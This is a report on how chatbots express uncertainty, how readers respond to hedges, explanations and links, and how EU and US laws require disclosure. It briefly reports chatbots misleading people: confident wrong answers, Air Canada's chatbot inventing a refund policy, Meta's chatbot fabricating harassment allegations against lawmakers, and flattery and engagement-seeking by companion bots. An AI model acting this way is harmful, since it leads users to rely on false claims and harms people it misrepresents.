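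The wording of the hedge also affected what people thought was causing the uncertainty. About 21% of the first-person group attributed it to the system's limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Someone who reads an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear whether these medicines are safe together" may conclude that a pharmacist wouldn't know either.

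First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a 5-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. Training on human ratings discourages hedges too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" further encourage models to guess.

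Their study, which used models from 2023, found that only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty unless the researchers asked for it. It also found that readers rely on plain statements about as much as confident ones. In an experiment on obscure capital cities, 25 people saw only the opening words of a reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge.

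Misplaced confidence can do lasting damage. In a 50-round game that told players the result of each decision, researchers had an AI agent give five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Players scored lower, and their scores stayed lower in later rounds, even after the agent's wording matched its accuracy again.

### Hedging in other languages

A hedge that works in English may not work in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to indicate how certain each answer was. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty. The rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

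The models broadly followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones like "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. The frequent hedging may not protect Japanese speakers, because bilingual people who did a task like the capital-cities one in both languages were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A hedge is weak evidence of doubt in a language where everyone hedges out of courtesy. A company that translated "I think" word for word could therefore give Japanese users a weaker warning than it intended.

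### Do the words match the confidence?

To test a model's hedges, researchers first need to know how people interpret them. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people to score how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and collected five scores per sentence. Only about a quarter of the 50,000 scores fell within one standard deviation of the average score from the raters who had followed the instructions most reliably. Carelessness probably caused much of this variation, but the variation also suggests that no wording will mean the same thing to everyone.

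Tao and colleagues then trained a small program to convert a hedge into a number, checked it against the sentences that had at least three of these consistent scores, and used it to test current models. Most, including GPT-5, did badly. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 48 percentage points when it answered normally and 34 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure. On an easier set, the errors were 25 and 21 points. Asking for a percentage instead lowered the error to 29 points on the hard set but raised it to 32 on the easier one. The researchers also improved a small model's hedging by training it on examples.

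If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, users could in principle learn what it meant, even though people use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges consistently, even if not as people do. For each sentence, they generated further answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged the confidence for each hedge and checked whether the average held for new questions.

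For GPT-5, the average missed the model's actual confidence by 11 percentage points on questions of the same kind and by 26 on a different kind. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points. In most models, though, the hedges all reflected similar levels of confidence. Much of the apparent order among phrases came from the difference between using a hedge and using none. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving out sentences without a hedge lowered the correlation between phrase rankings on different tasks from 0.86 to 0.39. A user can probably learn more from whether a chatbot hedges at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". These tests compare a model's words with its confidence, not with the truth, so a model could pass them and still be confidently wrong.

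Models also have trouble putting uncertainty into words when someone gives them the probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase for how certain the estimate was. These are separate questions, because a 65% chance of rain might come from forecasts that are all close to 65% or from forecasts that range from 30% to 95%.

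The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers. A model might, for example, use "likely" for a lower probability and "unlikely" for a higher one. The models did worse on certainty than on likelihood, and the subject of the prediction affected their choices. Giving them the summary figures directly reduced the effect of the subject but didn't fix the mismatch between phrases and numbers. Most of the nine models were small, so the best chatbots may do better, although GPT-5.4 was one of the nine.

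### Explanations

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and these details seem as if they should help people spot mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 US adults, who each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

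| Format | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When the answer was wrong and had no links, 65% of people said they would ask a follow-up question when shown no explanation, compared with only 28% when shown one.

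Users can spot an error if the explanation contradicts the answer. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with an inconsistent explanation, 70% of people still accepted it, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Explanations are therefore worth checking for contradictions, but a false claim, such as one about two medicines, may come with a consistent explanation.

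### Sources

Links to sources worked better than explanations. Compared with a bare answer, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may make it feel complete without helping people assess it. When Theta gave both, as many chatbots now do, people still benefited from the explanation when the answer was right, and they agreed with wrong answers about as often as when Theta gave a bare answer.

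Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, though. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. The difference may be partly because careful people were more likely to click, and they probably do better anyway.

Links can mislead users, as Seymour and colleagues found in interviews with 20 students. The students tended to trust factual claims with citations whatever website the link led to, and in most cases the citation alone convinced them. One said they "would not go the extra step" of looking at the website if the answer gave them what they needed. The researchers suggest that students expect citations to work as they do in academic papers, where the source normally supports the claim. They also point out that a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in the answer.

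These findings are compatible because a link helps people who open it, or who at least notice that its title doesn't fit, but may falsely reassure everyone else. Theta's links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the error. But links also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. Ordinary chatbots don't always provide such good sources. In the European broadcasters' audit, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems.

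One remedy is to make answers almost effortless to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. If it reports that 31.3% of South African mobile visitors abandoned their shopping carts, the user can hover over the number to see which visitors the chatbot counted and how it calculated the figure.

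The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. In one, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In the other, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with computer code or no explanation. A good signal should produce this pattern, although the studies measured ratings, not decisions. The method suits calculations better than medical advice, because the evidence for a number can fit in a small box.

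Seymour and colleagues propose something similar for ordinary questions, such as a button that opens the same question in a search engine. A user with a sore back could click it to compare the chatbot's answer with a health service's page, but would still have to judge which to believe.

### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, reports that the first version's default behaviours included "Express uncertainty", being as helpful as possible and respecting length limits. These defaults can conflict, because hedges lengthen an answer and some make it less useful. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. It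 also retired much of the detailed style guidance because, it said, more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. An honest answer should not sound surer than the evidence allows, but how much doubt to mention remains a matter of judgement.

The aims of the 2025 version also include preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A hedge can serve either aim, and users may suspect that it is there to protect the company. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, one participant thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a hedge that way has little reason to check the answer.

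Microsoft gives similar advice to designers of AI products. Its examples include "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…". It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users. Percentages need particular care because they look like measurements even when they have no good basis.

### How often to hedge

One objection to hedging is that if a chatbot added "I'm not sure" to every answer, users would learn to skip it, like a disclaimer at the bottom of the window. The usual reply, as with disclaimers, is to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

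Kim and colleagues measured how often people answered correctly when a system did or didn't use impersonal hedges. When the system was right, people answered correctly 94.8% of the time without a hedge and 83.1% with one. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 32.8% of the time without a hedge and 48.0% with one. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that gave 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, hedging every answer would lead people to answer correctly roughly 105 fewer times when the chatbot was right and 15 more times when it was wrong.

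| Answers with a hedge | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 886 |
| All | 796 |
| 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones | 888 |
| 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones | 896 |

Hedging every answer leads to 90 fewer correct decisions than hedging none. Selective hedging avoids that loss, but it is barely better than no hedging unless the chatbot rarely hedges when it is right. The benefit would be larger if false reassurance did more harm than needless doubt, as it often does with medicines, or if people paid more attention to hedges that were rare and usually justified.

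Selective hedging, like selective disclaimers, carries the risk that users will assume answers without a warning are safe. The 2024 experiment found no evidence of this. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the impersonal group were correct 32.8% of the time, almost the same as people who never saw a hedge (33.0%). People in the first-person group did better, at 43.6%. But the hedges were random, so participants had no good reason to treat an unhedged answer as safe. If a chatbot's hedges were usually right, users would have a reason, and they might well stop checking unhedged answers.

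## Legal duties to inform users

Developers mostly decide how often a chatbot hedges or links to its sources. The law instead imposes four separate duties: to tell people that they are talking to a machine, to mark machine-generated content, to warn of particular dangers, and not to deceive people about the product. The table shows how each duty applies in the case of the man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with warfarin.

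| Duty | Example | What the man learns about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is a machine | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Nothing he didn't know when he opened the chatbot |
| Mark generated content | A hidden code that software can detect | At most, that a machine wrote it |
| Warn of a danger | "Chatbots sometimes get medicine combinations wrong" | That this kind of answer needs checking |
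| Avoid deceptive claims | No advert that calls the chatbot as reliable as a pharmacist | Nothing directly, but he has one less bad reason to believe it |

Users can't learn about a chatbot's accuracy, bias or privacy from a notice that it is an AI system. The notice is equally true whether the chatbot is right 99% of the time or 60%, and whether the company deletes chats after a day or keeps them for five years. It is more useful where people might mistake the chatbot for a person, such as in an airline's help chat, where a customer might think an employee had promised a refund.

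### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties to inform the public are in Article 50, and the European Commission's *Article 50* page has the text as amended this year. Some of these duties apply to providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, and others to deployers, who use a system in their work.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. Providers are exempt where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to BSI, the British standards body, the Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, so it may not cover even ChatGPT. Another exception covers systems authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Users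 must get a clear and accessible notice by their first interaction, but Article 50 does not require providers to repeat it.

Providers must also mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. They need not mark standard editing help, or output that leaves the user's own material substantially unchanged. Systems used to fight crime are again exempt.

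Deployers must tell people when a system is recognising their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. They must also disclose deepfakes, although for an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. If they publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest, they must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. This duty doesn't cover an answer about ibuprofen in a private chat, because nobody has published it. All these duties have exceptions for fighting crime.

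Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The extra time did not apply to the duty to tell users that they are talking to AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS.

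The Commission says it aims to help people recognise AI and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Article 50 may well do that, but a provider can comply with every paragraph of it without telling users that its chatbot makes things up.

The amendments also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened small companies. Both versions cover staff and others who operate a system on the company's behalf, so neither requires companies to teach users like the man with the sore back.

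### Companion laws in twelve states

American states have focused on companion chatbots, after reports of emotional dependence and suicide among users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares the twelve state companion laws passed by 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

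| | Usual rule | States that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Business and other narrow uses | Exempt | Hawaii has no such exemption |
| Extra protection for minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and dependency | New York and Rhode Island had none in these laws |
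| Crisis measures | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs |

The first row matters most to ordinary users. Someone who asks ChatGPT only about recipes and medicines might not think of it as a companion, but the broader definition could still cover it.

All twelve laws require a clear statement that the user is talking to AI. Some states require it only at the start, others require repeated or permanent notices, and several are stricter for minors. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least once a day and in conversations longer than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. Washington also requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to minors.

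The crisis measures require more of companies than a notice does, because the system has to recognise what a user has written and respond to it. Oregon requires providers to draw on clinical best practice when they decide how the system responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring such thoughts. The user still has to ring the number, but it appears when they may need it, whereas a daily reminder appears regardless of what they write.

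### Do reminders help?

New York's legislators required reminders partly because companion chatbots are, by the Senate's account, often used by "vulnerable people of all ages looking for someone to talk to". The governor's announcement, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, adds that these systems may remember personal details and that companies design them to keep users engaged. A reminder interrupts a long session, and people who remember that the chatbot has no feelings might become less attached to it.

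Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. The radio station WUWM reports that it could also encourage users to reveal secrets without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

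They also worry that if a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel supported, a reminder that it isn't human may make them feel more alone. Campos-Castillo suggests that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but one case can't show that a reminder would cause such a wish.

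There is very little direct evidence on either side. A direct test would randomly assign users of companion apps to get regular reminders or none, then track their dependence and distress for weeks. Cheng's experiment with replies labelled as AI suggests that reminders may do little against flattery, but it didn't test repeated reminders or attachment. An experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* points against part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument. People opened up somewhat more to a chatbot that had a human name and introduced itself as human, even when they suspected it was a bot. Users might therefore confide slightly less in a chatbot that says it is a machine. But the experiment tested introductions, not reminders to people who already have a relationship with a chatbot.

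Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but they want research on how to word them and when to send or pause them. Timing matters because a reminder on a three-hour timer may appear while a user is describing a bereavement. Telling a lonely person "You are not talking to a human" also doesn't suggest anything they could do. A reminder that suggested ringing a friend or a helpline might work better, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

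### New York's ban on features for minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that relies much less on notices. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors from 1 January 2027. These include output suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings, flattery and sycophancy, sexually explicit material, and encouragement to self-harm, keep secrets or avoid seeking help. Displaying a warning doesn't exempt a company from these rules, and any contract term that waives liability under the law is void.

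The law covers any generative AI system with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to much more than companion apps. It exempts customer service, technical help and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

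Adults in New York will probably get the same restricted chatbot as a 15-year-old until they pass an age check. A company may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and it can't take the user's word for it. It must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

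The restrictions have drawbacks. One bars the chatbot from using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to act like an old friend, but a teenager who mentioned a penicillin allergy last week will have to mention it again. The ban on flattery is hard to apply because the law doesn't define flattery, and a reply that seems kind to one reader may seem sycophantic to another.

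The state's Business Council opposed an earlier version, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That seems exaggerated for the final law, which restricts features rather than chatbots themselves. However, a company that finds compliance too difficult could exclude minors altogether.

### The accuracy warning that New York rejected

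No US state appears to require an on-screen warning about accuracy. New York came close with the State Senate's *S. 934--A*, which would have required companies to display a clear notice that the output of a generative AI system "may be inaccurate". The legislature finished passing the bill on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and a lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* thought it would probably be the first such law in the country.

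New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill on 20 November that would have required AI accuracy warnings. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to applying one rule to every system regardless of context. The bill would have covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, and might have violated federal free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Clyde Vanel, one of its sponsors, hopes for a compromise next year. He said he and the governor could discuss how to disclose, provided they agree that "some sort of disclosure is important".

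The bill probably wouldn't have helped users much, because ChatGPT already shows such a warning and general warnings have had weak effects in most experiments. It would have made more difference to services like Grok, which has its warning in its terms rather than on the screen where users type. A required notice might even have helped companies in court, by letting them argue that they had given the warning the law required.

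Vanel and the other sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two of them. A notice can do little for victims like these lawmakers and the falsely accused teacher, because they were not the ones reading the chatbot's answers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

If a company's chatbot gives a false answer, the company may be liable even if the correct answer was elsewhere on its website. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused his claim.

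Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible. Blanchard and colleagues note that the correct policy was on another part of the website, but that this did not excuse the false answer. This seems right, because a customer can't know which part of a company's website to believe, and people use a chatbot to avoid reading the rest.

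The decision is an unreliable guide to other cases. It concerned a company's chatbot describing that company's own policy, which the company could easily have checked. OpenAI, by contrast, has no control over facts such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and it can't check every answer in advance. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a prominent warning beside the chatbot's answer would have protected the airline from liability. But it suggests that companies shouldn't rely on a help page to tell users about their chatbot's weaknesses, since users may never open it.

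Courts have treated lawyers differently. Blanchard and colleagues point out that when lawyers file invented precedents, judges regard this as a failure to verify, not an excusable error by the tool. The two approaches are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever was best able to check. Moffatt had only the website, while Air Canada knew its own fares and lawyers know how to look up a case.

### Failure to warn and deception

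In a failure-to-warn claim, an injured person argues that a company knew or should have known about a danger and didn't warn of it adequately. They usually also have to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. The company can cite research on disclaimers to argue that a better warning would have changed nothing, while the injured person can cite the same research to argue that the disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window was never adequate.

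Suppose a man bleeds after taking two medicines together, and research shows that a specific warning stops 30% of people from combining them. In a civil court, he generally has to show that the warning would more likely than not have stopped him. The 30% figure alone isn't enough, although some American courts presume that people heed adequate warnings. His case would be stronger if he could show that he usually calls his pharmacist when a leaflet tells him to.

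The duty not to deceive is different because nobody has to predict what a warning would have done. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it nationally in the United States, and states have their own consumer protection laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. The courts have yet to rule on these claims. Under deception law, a company generally can't correct a misleading headline claim in small print. A developer that advertised its chatbot as a doctor in your pocket could still be breaking the law even if every answer ended with "AI can make mistakes".

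### Who should do the work?

The main objection to disclosure is that it leaves users to prevent harm when they are the least able to do so. The company has engineers, test results and records of past failures, while a user asking about a sore back may have no doctor to check the answer with. People who know less about AI also tend to be keener to use it. Once the company has displayed its warning, users who don't check an answer can seem to be at fault.

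The size of the problem depends on the kind of chatbot. If an airline's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same false answer about refunds, and each spends ten minutes checking it, the checking takes about 167 hours in total. The airline could correct the answer once, so it would be strange to make the customers check it. But a general chatbot might give 1,000 people 1,000 different false answers, with no single correction to make. Some answers are also wrong only because the user left something out, such as that they take warfarin.

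Supporters of disclosure reply that people can't choose without information. This argument is strongest for privacy, where there may be no error to fix. One person is happy for a company to keep their chats for years in return for a better memory feature, while another would never have used the chatbot on those terms, and neither can decide sensibly without knowing what the company keeps. The argument is much weaker for bias, which users usually can't detect in the answers they get.

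Besides warnings, the law could require fixes to the product, such as connecting it to a verified source or having staff review risky answers before they reach users. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish these fixes, which improve the answer, from warnings, which only affect how the user treats the answer.

Requiring companies to test their products gives information to people who can use it. In September 2026, California passed a law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can benefit without reading the assessments if auditors and journalists read them. Tests could also reveal unequal treatment. But a company can pass an audit that looks for the wrong things.

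When the victim isn't the user, restricting the product is the obvious choice, because a notice to the user wouldn't protect the victim. The EU's 2026 amendments ban systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also ban systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material.

Restrictions are harder to write for ordinary conversation because an LLM's replies vary. Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, but almost any chatbot is capable of a bad reply once in ten million conversations. In New York, if a chatbot sent a million replies to minors and one in 10,000 was flattering, that would be 100 flattering replies. If courts counted each of these as a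 violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, at $25,000 per violation. The EU's test refers to reasonable safeguards, which seems fairer to a developer that has tried hard but leaves more to argue about after someone has been hurt.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels, restrict content, ban chatbots for minors or require age checks for everyone. Ambrose prefers parental controls and a setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. Parents would need to turn this setting on only once per device, which is far less work than checking answers. But it would do nothing for a child whose parents never turn it on, or for a lonely adult.
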